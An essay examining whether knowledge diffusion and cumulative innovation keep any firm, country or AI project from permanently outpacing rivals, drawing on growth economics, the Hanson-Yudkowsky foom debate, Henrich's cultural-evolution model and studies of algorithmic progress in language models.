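# Whether the spread of knowledge and cumulative innovation stop any group from permanently outpacing the rest

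## Why a leader in knowledge might, or might not, keep pulling ahead

A technological leader is the group, whether a firm, a country or a civilisation, with the most advanced knowledge in some field. Economists and historians have long studied how groups gain and lose that position. People use what they already know to find out more, so a group that is ahead might get further ahead. But other groups can learn what the leader has learned, often for much less than it cost to discover. Since 2008, researchers have also debated whether a single artificial intelligence (AI) project could outrun all the others.

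In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed why the leading nation is not vastly ahead of the second. The report forms the last chapter of Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Many accounts of economic growth assume increasing returns to knowledge: the more a society knows, the more it gains from the next thing it learns. On that assumption, the leader's returns should compound and its lead should keep growing. Yudkowsky's answer was that knowledge spreads across borders. He compared China, then growing at about 8% a year, with Australia, at about 3%, and argued that China was growing faster because it was cheaply importing knowledge that others had already paid to produce, not because it was better at inventing.

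A reader commenting on *New report*, the post that announced Yudkowsky's paper, objected that civilisations that exchanged little information did diverge, with pre-Columbian America and sub-Saharan Africa both falling far behind Europe. China, which also had little contact with Europe until fairly recently, was ahead at some times and behind at others. Yudkowsky was explaining why countries *in contact* stay close, so these examples count less against his answer than they seem to, but they do count against any general rule that leads are short. China's history also suggests that isolation allows a lasting lead but does not guarantee one.

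### Why knowledge can spread at all

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer treated technology as nonrival and only partly excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A loaf of bread is both. The design for a machine is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once, and copying the drawings costs little compared with producing them the first time. Whether a design is excludable depends on the law and the technical means of protecting it. The owner of a computer program can encrypt it or sue people who copy it, but both take effort and neither works perfectly.

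His example of a disk-drive maker shows where increasing returns come from. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output without a second design. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design and got a 30-megabyte drive, doubling every input would have tripled the storage it produced. Nonrivalry therefore lets a leader spread the cost of an idea over more production, but it also lets followers use the idea without taking it away from the leader. Whether the leader keeps pulling ahead then depends a lot on how well it can stop them from using it.

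Some knowledge is harder to pass on than a design. Romer contrasted a design with the ability to add, which belongs to a particular person. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when its owner dies. A rival who obtains a leader's designs may still lack people who can work from them.

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge, by any route, from a group that has it to groups that do not. When a baker shares a cake recipe with a neighbour, the neighbour learns it and the baker can still make the cake. Cumulative innovation is improvement in which each step builds on earlier steps, mostly made by other people. For example, French bicycle makers of the 1860s put pedals on the front wheel, English makers later ran a chain to the rear wheel instead, and in 1888 John Dunlop patented an air-filled tyre for the bicycle. We can expect cumulative innovation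 to widen a lead if the leader makes most of the steps and keeps them to itself, but to narrow it if many groups contribute steps and share them freely.

### Catching up, keeping within reach, changing places

People who say that leads are temporary may mean that followers catch up completely, that the gap between leader and follower never exceeds some limit, or that another group takes the lead. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

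Two measures describe how far a follower is behind the leader. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach a level after the leader has reached it. The level gap is the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's at one moment. Suppose a leader's output per worker starts at 100 and doubles every ten years, while two followers both start at 50. One copies everything the leader does, ten years late. The other copies nothing, and its output per worker doubles only every twenty years.

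| Year | Leader | Follower that copies | Level gap | Follower on its own | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2 | 200 | 8 |
| 60 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 2 | 400 | 16 |

The copying follower never catches up, and in absolute terms it falls further behind, from 50 units to 3,200. But its time lag stays at ten years and its level gap stays at two, so by these measures the gap is bounded. The isolated follower's time lag grows from ten years to forty, and its level gap doubles every twenty years. If that never reversed, it would be permanent outpacing, whereas a large but stable gap is not, however unpleasant it may be for those behind.

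A follower that copies the leader with a fixed lag stays a constant ratio behind only if the leader grows at a steady rate. With a ten-year lag, the leader would be at four times the follower's level if it doubled every five years, and at more than a thousand times if it doubled every year. The gap therefore widens under superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises over time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that if countries grow in this way, an initial economic lead widens until the leader produces more than 99% of world output. It finds one objection fairly convincing, that laggards might keep up by copying. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only through a concerted effort to prevent diffusion.

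Real countries show that one of the three claims can be true without the others. Moses Abramovitz, in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), set out the economists' usual reason for expecting followers to gain on leaders. When a leader replaces an old machine, it gains only the progress made since it bought that machine. A follower's old machine was already out of date when it was new, so replacing it with the best available brings a bigger jump. The further behind a country is, the faster it can grow, and the advantage fades as the gap closes. Abramovitz added that this holds only if the country has the education and institutions to use the new methods. He also noted that the simple catch-up hypothesis gives no reason to expect any country to overtake another.

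He then looked at output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The lead passed from Britain to the United States towards the end of the nineteenth century. Productivity levels in the 15 countries other than the United States became much more similar, with the standard deviation divided by the mean falling from 0.5 to 0.15. But on average, those countries made no net gain on the United States in more than a century.

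This does not prove that the gap is bounded. Abramovitz thought that American productivity in 1870 owed a good deal to plentiful farmland, and that this mattered far less by 1979. If so, the other countries must on average have lost ground in the things a country can copy. His sample also consisted entirely of countries that had industrialised successfully, and he doubted that a wider one would show the same convergence. On the other hand, an observer in 1950 could have wrongly concluded that the United States would outpace the others permanently. Its lead seems to have grown between 1870 and 1929 and grew again across the Second World War, but it shrank markedly in the decades that followed.

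A follower can also overtake the leader without copying much from it. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon built a model in which skill gained by practice stays within a country. While one technology lasts, the leader gets more practice and pulls further ahead. Then a new technology arrives that is better in the long run but at first less productive than the old one is for the experienced leader. The leader's firms, which pay high wages, have no reason to switch. Firms in the follower country adopt it because their wages are low and they have little experience to lose. They improve with practice, and their country may eventually overtake the leader. Brezis and colleagues had in mind the eighteenth-century Dutch, who were so strong in shipping, banking and trade that cotton spinning had little appeal, and the somewhat poorer English,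 who adopted it. By the estimates they cite, Dutch income per head was about one and a half times the British in 1700, and below it by 1820.

The model assumes that experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one. Where skill carries over, the leader should stay ahead with the new technology too. The model also does not predict when the leader will be overtaken, or whether it will be. The paper raised the possibility that Japan was overtaking the United States, which did not happen. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that a widening lead will be permanent, even where no know-how leaks to others.

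### The 2008 debate and Hanson's list

Yudkowsky's puzzle grew out of a long argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In late 2008, Yudkowsky, who worked at what became the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Hanson in a series of blog posts. They discussed whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind, an event they nicknamed "foom". Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Drawing on the economics of growth, he expected gradual development in which most innovations spread among many actors. Yudkowsky replied that those models assume nobody ever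 improves the human brain, and that they would fail once researchers could modify it.

In a post of 16 November 2008, Hanson framed the question in terms of ordinary competition. He asked how much better the best product will be than the second best, the average or the worst when several firms are making the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed 15 factors, five of which bear directly on whether knowledge keeps rivals close.

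Information leaks, shared standards and interdependence all narrow the gap between the best and the second best. The more competitors can learn about each other's work through leaks, the more they copy whatever is best. Shared standards make leaks more useful, because a clever new part helps a rival far more if it fits the rival's machine. Interdependence works through trade. When firms buy inputs from one another, the winner's success also brings income to its suppliers, some of which may be its competitors.

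The spread is wider when design is lumpy, by which Hanson meant that quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Suppose two equally good firms have even odds of getting any choice right. If one choice decides everything, half the time one firm succeeds and the other fails. If a hundred small choices count equally, each firm will get about fifty right, and they will usually finish within ten of each other. Cumulative advantage also widens the spread, because past wins bring resources that help to win again. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled this for rival blocs of countries developing AI. In some of its scenarios, wide use of AI earns returns that pay for further investment, and early advantages compound, but in others the blocs converge.

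A single lucky choice can open a large gap, but the gap will then hold steady or shrink as others copy the choice, unless something such as cumulative advantage makes it grow. A group can outpace the rest permanently only if its cumulative advantage keeps outweighing the effects of leaks, standards and trade. Hanson noted that with more competitors, the best beats the second best by less but beats the average by more, so close rivals can restrain the leader even while most groups fall far behind.

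Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added others, including how much competitors differ in basic design (which makes one firm's ideas harder for another to use) and what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams who build tools. He put more weight on leaks, which he thought were much more common in the farming and industrial eras than in the early history of life. He also thought AI progress was unlikely to be lumpy, that is, to depend on a few large advances, according to a summary of his later views by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

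## How small improvements accumulate across a population

Researchers who study cultural evolution have tried to explain how small advances add up to technologies that no single person could have invented. People copy each other's methods closely enough that most of a method survives from one generation to the next, but mistakes and experiments make each version slightly different. Learners tend to prefer the versions that work best, and the next generation starts from those. Skill builds up across generations only if this preference for better versions improves it more than imperfect copying reduces it.

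Suppose the best net-maker in a village has ten apprentices. Nine make worse nets than she does, but the tenth tries a different fibre and, by luck, makes better ones. If the next apprentices learn from him, the village keeps the improvement. Without that luck, the village's best nets would have been worse after she died, and later apprentices would have started from those.

Larger populations contain more inventors, and a tool is less likely to die out when more people know how to make it. Contact between groups also lets people combine ideas from different places, as the 2023 paper *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* points out.

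### Henrich's model

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich worked out when the gains exceed the losses. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical learner ends up less skilled than that person by α (alpha), which is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching. β (beta) measures how much learners differ from one another because they misunderstand different things, experiment or get lucky. These differences mean that a few learners may become better than the person they copied, and the more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be.

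Henrich assumed that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. The expected difference between the best of N learners and the teacher is then

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The average skill of the population changes by the same amount each generation. If the result is positive, the best learner outdoes the teacher, the next generation copies that learner, and skill accumulates. If it is negative, skill drains away even though everyone copies the best person available. The smallest number of learners that can sustain a skill is e^(α/β − 0.577).

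The table sets β at 1 and compares 5,000 learners with 800, which was Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania. The α values are only illustrative. Henrich hoped archaeologists would one day estimate real ones by experiment.

| Skill | α | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | about 83 | +4.1 | +2.3 |
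| Harder | 7 | about 616 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Hardest | 8 | about 1,674 | +1.1 | −0.7 |

Only about one learner in 3,000 outdoes the teacher at the hardest skill. In a population of 5,000 learners, someone does so in about four out of five generations, but in a population of 800, this happens in only about one out of four. The smaller population keeps improving its easy skills but loses the hardest one.

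Differences between learners help, even though most are mistakes, because the next generation copies only the best result. Each additional learner helps less as the group grows. Because the equation contains the logarithm of N, the number of learners, doubling N adds the same 0.69β whether a group grows from 500 to 1,000 or from five million to ten million.

N counts the people who learn from one another, wherever they live, so a small band that often meets its neighbours can have a large N. Henrich also considered the case where people copy the best person only some of the time and otherwise copy their parents. Skill then rises or falls more slowly, but the number of learners needed to sustain it stays the same.

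### Laboratory tests

Archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom, so several teams have studied this kind of learning in small groups in the laboratory. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) set up chains in which each generation of beginners learned from the one before. In some chains a beginner could study the work of one predecessor, and in others the work of five. People with five predecessors kept getting better at a task in an image-editing program. They also had markedly more success with complex knots, according to the review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*.

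Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested whether small groups lose difficult skills. They showed each group how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex tool that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely than larger ones to permanently lose the complex tool and fall back on the simple one, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues recount in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. However, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. For instance, a large group can have a better best member than a small group even if its average member is no better.

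Another experiment went against the theory more directly. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, measured how far people's paper planes flew, and found that the smaller populations improved most over the generations. In Henrich's model, extra learners never do any harm. Population size matters less for skills that are easy to copy, as making paper planes may be, but that could only explain larger populations doing no better than smaller ones, not doing worse.

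Groups may also do well partly because their members put in more total hours than one person working alone. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) held total working time equal and found that individuals who kept at the task alone greatly outperformed groups whose members could learn from each other. This suggests that some experiments overstate how much of a group's success comes from copying. It does not show that societies could do without social learning, because nobody outside the laboratory can practise for several lifetimes.

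The best-known experiment on how connections within a group affect cultural accumulation is Derex and Boyd's (2016) *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They asked 144 students in groups of six to find a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* explains that a group had to make two separate intermediate discoveries before it could find the best treatments. In some groups, all six members could see each other's solutions throughout. The other groups worked as three pairs that exchanged members twice, according to the review *Collective minds*.

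*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58% of the partly connected groups reached the most complex remedies, while none of the fully connected groups did. When everyone can see everyone else's work, they tend to settle on whichever approach does well first, and may never make a second discovery to combine with it. Pairs that work apart are more likely to try different approaches, and can combine their discoveries when they swap members. However, the study had only 24 groups, and its task rewarded combining discoveries. Where one approach is plainly the best, separate groups would mostly waste time finding it again.

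Derex and Boyd had found something similar a year earlier. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015) reports an experiment with people and computer-controlled learners in which large, only partly connected populations produced the most complex inventions. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) reports more mixed results from a model. Denser networks always developed ideas further but produced fewer different innovations, and the average payoff was highest at medium density. In fully connected networks, accumulation grew with the logarithm of population size, much as in Henrich's equation.

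### Tasmania and other isolated places

Henrich used his model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People probably walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians, 200 km to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, several kinds of net and sewn bark canoes.

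Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills their ancestors possessed. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also became rarer and vanished by about 3,800 years ago, although the waters were full of fish. Stone tools, meanwhile, improved slightly. We would expect this mixture if a fall in population size harms only the skills that are hard to copy. Henrich assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so his explanation does not require Tasmanians to have been less intelligent than other people.

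Some archaeologists proposed instead that the Tasmanians sensibly gave up tools that were not worth making in a cold maritime climate. Henrich compared them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a similar climate further from the equator. The Fuegians had bows, fishing nets, harpoons, sewn clothing and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology among 23 foraging peoples. They lived on tropical islands 50 km off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, so isolation might explain their simple technology, but a cold climate cannot.

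Vaesen, Collard and colleagues disputed most of this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They wrote that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If a shortage of learners had caused the loss, these skills should have disappeared first. Another critic has suggested that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answered that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not.

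The two sides disagree about what boats the Tasmanians had. Vaesen and colleagues count making seaworthy bark canoes among the difficult skills the Tasmanians kept, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming. When Henrich and eight colleagues replied to the critique, they set Tasmania aside for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

The evidence that Tasmanians lost *difficult* skills therefore looks thin. There is much better evidence that they ended up with far fewer kinds of tool than the mainlanders, so the isolated group fell behind whether it lost the other tools or never developed them.

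In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer reasoned that more people produce more ideas, so among regions with no contact, those that began with more people should advance faster. He compared the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas had separated. By about 1500, their levels of technology followed the order of their size, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. This fits the theory, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in their crops, animals and climates.

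### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

A fairer test compares many societies and allows for other causes. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) studied ten fishing and farming peoples on Pacific islands and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

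Mark Collard, who led the 2013 study, was nevertheless one of the critics in 2016. He and Vaesen counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and one of 45 food-producing groups supported the population-size explanation. The other six found no relationship with population size once they allowed for other factors, and in four of them complex tools were associated only with environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, who can practise one difficult craft full-time. Neither of the two supportive studies allowed for this, so specialisation might explain their results.

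Henrich and colleagues replied that several of the negative studies had counted the wrong people, because a census of a hunter-gatherer group is a poor measure of N if the group constantly exchanges ideas with its neighbours. This is reasonable, and it may explain why island peoples fit the theory better, since the sea limits who can learn from whom. But it also makes the theory difficult to refute, because unless researchers measure contact separately, a defender can always say that a small group with complex tools must have had a large network.

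The critics also doubted that people seek out the best teacher. They cited fieldwork in which children in small societies learned mostly from their parents, and simulations in which population size made no difference if everyone learned only from a parent or copied the majority. Henrich and colleagues answered that people usually start with their parents and later turn to someone better. In one study, the Aka of the central African forests said they learned most skills from a parent, but the study also reported that young men learned to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters. Under Henrich's equation, population size matters even if people do only a little of this kind of learning.

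Vaesen and colleagues also objected that people who catch 100 fish a day with nets need not abandon them if they become less skilful and catch 90. They could practise more, trade or live on the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues replied that for many tools the decline is less gradual. People who forget how to make a bowstring have no working bow, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless too. Probably both kinds of decline happen, depending on the tool.

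The answer also depends on what "complex" means. Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) looked at how far the parts of a technology depend on one another, and found that population size then mattered much less. Overall, the claim that more people produce more complex tools is unproven for hunter-gatherers and somewhat better supported for farmers and islanders. The claim that isolation holds a group back has stronger support, since it rests on contact as well as population size.

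### What isolation does to a lead

Henrich's equation gives a rough estimate of how much a leading group would slow down if it cut itself off. Suppose everyone in a field has been learning from everyone else, and the leading group has a tenth of the learners. If contact then stops in both directions, the leader's improvement per generation falls by 2.3β, while everyone else's falls by only 0.1β. The others gain on the leader by 2.2β each generation and eventually overtake it. If the leader had nine-tenths of the learners instead, its improvement would fall by only 0.1β and everyone else's by 2.3β, so the others would fall further behind every generation.

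A leader would do even better if it could learn from others while keeping its own discoveries secret. With a tenth of the learners, its lead would grow by only about 0.1β per generation, but it would keep growing for as long as the learning went one way. Such one-way learning may be hard to maintain, and secrecy can also slow the group that practises it.

These gaps would not necessarily grow for ever, either. Henrich's equation has no upper limit on skill, but learning takes time and effort, and each generation has to master what exists before it can add anything. When Alex Mesoudi included that time and effort in a model in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011), complexity rose for a while and then levelled off. A leading group near this limit would slow down, giving the others a chance to narrow the gap.

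A leader might still gain from keeping its distance for a while. The successful groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment worked in separate pairs, and a leader that works apart may likewise find things its rivals would miss. But those pairs also swapped members, and a leader that never exchanged people or ideas with other groups would have to make every intermediate discovery itself.

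## Incremental improvement in software

Hanson expected most progress in tools to come from many people making small changes, which would make it hard for a group working alone to pull ahead, however good its first idea. Software is a good test of this. People use programs to write better programs, so a group with better software might use it to extend its lead. Researchers can also sometimes measure progress by running old and new programs side by side.

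### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, exaggerates a real process in which people use one kind of tool to improve another. Sometimes these improvements form a loop, as when a better lathe cuts better screws that go into a better lathe. Hanson thought that a tight loop could produce a burst of improvement, but that most bursts soon run out. By his count, no more than three in human history were big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy for long, and UberTool's founders believe they have found another such burst.

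The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. He then led a skilled team that spent years building such tools. In San Francisco in 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext (text that links to other text), video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

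Most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and these usually accumulate as a large community builds and uses the tools. Hanson did not think Engelbart's team had missed a few key ideas, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Engelbart's story is only one case, and it did not test UberTool's plan of keeping improvements private, because he showed his tools in public and never tried to outpace everyone else. His team might also have achieved more with steadier funding. Still, the team had used its own tools for years, and Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made it radically more productive, even at improving them.

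Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's team could not have outpaced the rest, but for a different reason. He argued that most of the work of writing or inventing happens in the brain, where software could not help. Suppose Engelbart expected cutting and pasting text to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, and writers would be hardly any better at thinking up the next tool. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it optimises its own code, it may become 50% faster, but it gets no better at finding further improvements, so the gain comes only once.

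The team also depended on everyone else. If a group makes 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky imagined a group facing a world with a thousand times as many brains. The group's tools first make it 50% more productive, then another 10%, then another 1%. Together, these gains make the group about 1.67 times as productive, but it can still do less than 0.2% of what the rest of the world can.

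Engineers use computers to design computers, yet no firm or country has turned an early lead in computing into a lasting one. Yudkowsky argued that this is because a software company still buys its chips and electricity from others, and its private improvements do not make those suppliers better. He also guessed that someone given a modern computer with modern software in 1950 could not have used it to take over the world.

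The two therefore largely agreed about human teams. But Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could improve its own thinking might also do the work that Engelbart had to leave to thousands of other engineers.

### Architecture and content

In the debate, architecture meant the basic design of a mind, and content meant what the mind knows. If architecture matters most, progress will come in a few large steps, and one AI project might leap ahead by finding the right design. If content matters most, no project is likely to find more than a small part of it.

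In a 2010 post, Hanson argued that minds, like cities, have so many interdependent parts that they are best improved gradually. One estimate valued the land in and around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002, and he attributed most of that value to how people there are organised. In principle, someone with a deep theory of cities could build a far better city, earn trillions from it, and spend the money on developing a still better theory. Nobody worries about this happening, because cities work well mainly by getting many details right, and no one understands enough of those details to redesign a whole city.

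The comparison with cities seems weaker for software. A programmer can often run ten versions of a program and keep the best, which nobody can do with New York, so large redesigns should be easier to try. Hanson accepted that changes might cost less in a city built from scratch, but he replied that the builder still has to know which changes are good.

He also made a more general argument. In his reading of research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small innovations, and the rarer big ones usually need small ones to support them. Improvements also come from a wide range of users and builders, so the more users the better. A million users will try a programming language on far more kinds of problems than its designers could think of.

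Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and its overall layout is similar to a chimpanzee's. Yet humans do science, while nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. This suggests that fairly modest changes in design can produce a huge difference in ability. Hanson answered that the key human advantage was culture, which let people accumulate insights from one another. These explanations are compatible, since a change in the brain may have made so much culture possible.

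Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the work of the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s, Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. It improved itself for a while and then stopped finding useful changes. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and began Cyc, a huge database of everyday facts entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only English words arranged in a structure that the machine did not understand.

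*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later essay that scored their predictions, judged that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, whose database the most advanced AI systems don't need. But it favoured Hanson on whether improvements would spread. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to have such different designs that an improvement to one would seldom help another, although by 2011 he acknowledged that chess programs had gained from sharing techniques. Hanson expected designs to become more alike as the field matured, as they had in other technologies. Most of the field has since settled on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. A better transformer can help with speech, images and text.

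Hanson was right that capable systems would need an enormous amount of content, but he was too hopeful about entering it by hand. The success of the transformer also complicates his view. It is a shared standard that helps small improvements spread, but it is also an architectural idea, and possibly a very important one.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Researchers can measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing an improved one needs to do the same job. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reviewed several such measurements in *Algorithmic progress in language models* before making their own.

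Some of the clearest examples of incremental improvement in software come from linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. CPLEX, a commercial linear programming program, became more than 1,000 times faster over successive versions between 1988 and 1995. A later comparison of programs from about 2001 and 2020 found that better algorithms had made linear programming nine times faster, and a harder version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, 50 times faster.

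If the gains were steady, CPLEX doubled its speed about every eight months in the earlier period, while linear programming solvers took about six years to double theirs in the later one. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the studies used different programs and test problems, but they suggest that progress in a field can come in bursts.

Another team tested SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions at once. It ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better software had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

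Comparisons like these separate software from hardware well, but they do not show whether the software improved through one large idea or many small ones, because each new version contains many changes. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware. Progress therefore varies greatly between kinds of problem, though it may be smooth within some of them.

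A machine learning test comes closer to showing that small changes add up. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network that recognised handwritten digits. He kept it the same size but updated several training techniques, which cut its errors by 60%. The gain required no new architecture, though someone using 1989 methods would have had to work out each technique.

### How lumpy is progress in language models?

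The best-studied case is language models, which learn to predict text. Their first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and it falls as developers make the model larger, train it on more text or improve their methods.

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to an equation of this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

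Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. A, B, α and β are constants, and α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. To account for better methods, the team assumed that they have the same effect as increasing the parameters and text, each by a fixed percentage every year. The yearly growth that best fits the data is the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

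The computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, training would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. The computing that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so added computing contributed more than better methods.

The team estimated that the transformer, introduced in 2017, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven. This large jump makes up only about a fifth of the total progress, or nearly two years' worth. These shares are calculated with logarithms because efficiency gains multiply, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold one. By this estimate, most of the progress came from other changes, as Hanson might have expected.

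This method is poorly suited to detecting sudden, large advances because it assumes steady improvement. Ho and colleagues warned that it could not reliably estimate the gains from specific innovations. It also could not distinguish better algorithms from better training text. Because methods and computing budgets improved together, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual causes of algorithmic progress by experiment. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the computing. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer. The small improvements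 therefore added up, but they partly overlapped, since multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, which takes little computing, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023. They also worked out the gain from the 2022 Chinchilla rule, which changed how developers divide their computing between bigger models and more text. This change also matters more at large scale.

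| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the progress that the team could explain. This looks much lumpier than Hanson expected, or than Ho and colleagues found when they credited the transformer with about a fifth of progress. Their estimate differs mainly because they assumed that the transformer lowers loss by the same proportion at every scale, so their equation could not show an advantage that grows with scale. They also tried equations in which the effect of scale changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well, so their data cannot settle which picture is right.

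The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 relies on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to train transformers at scale than LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two big changes still explained most of the progress when the team varied the difference in scaling by up to 25% in either direction. I am therefore less sure of the exact share than of the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

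Neither study provides much evidence about training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that developers have gained most by choosing and creating better text. It contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with the newer Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Some of Qwen3's advantage may therefore come from training on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks.

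Patel and Han tested this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared improvements in model design since GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with improvements in public collections of training text over roughly the same years. The older collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Newer ones draw on the whole internet, and their makers train separate programs to pick out the most useful pages. On what the essay calls a naive reading, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

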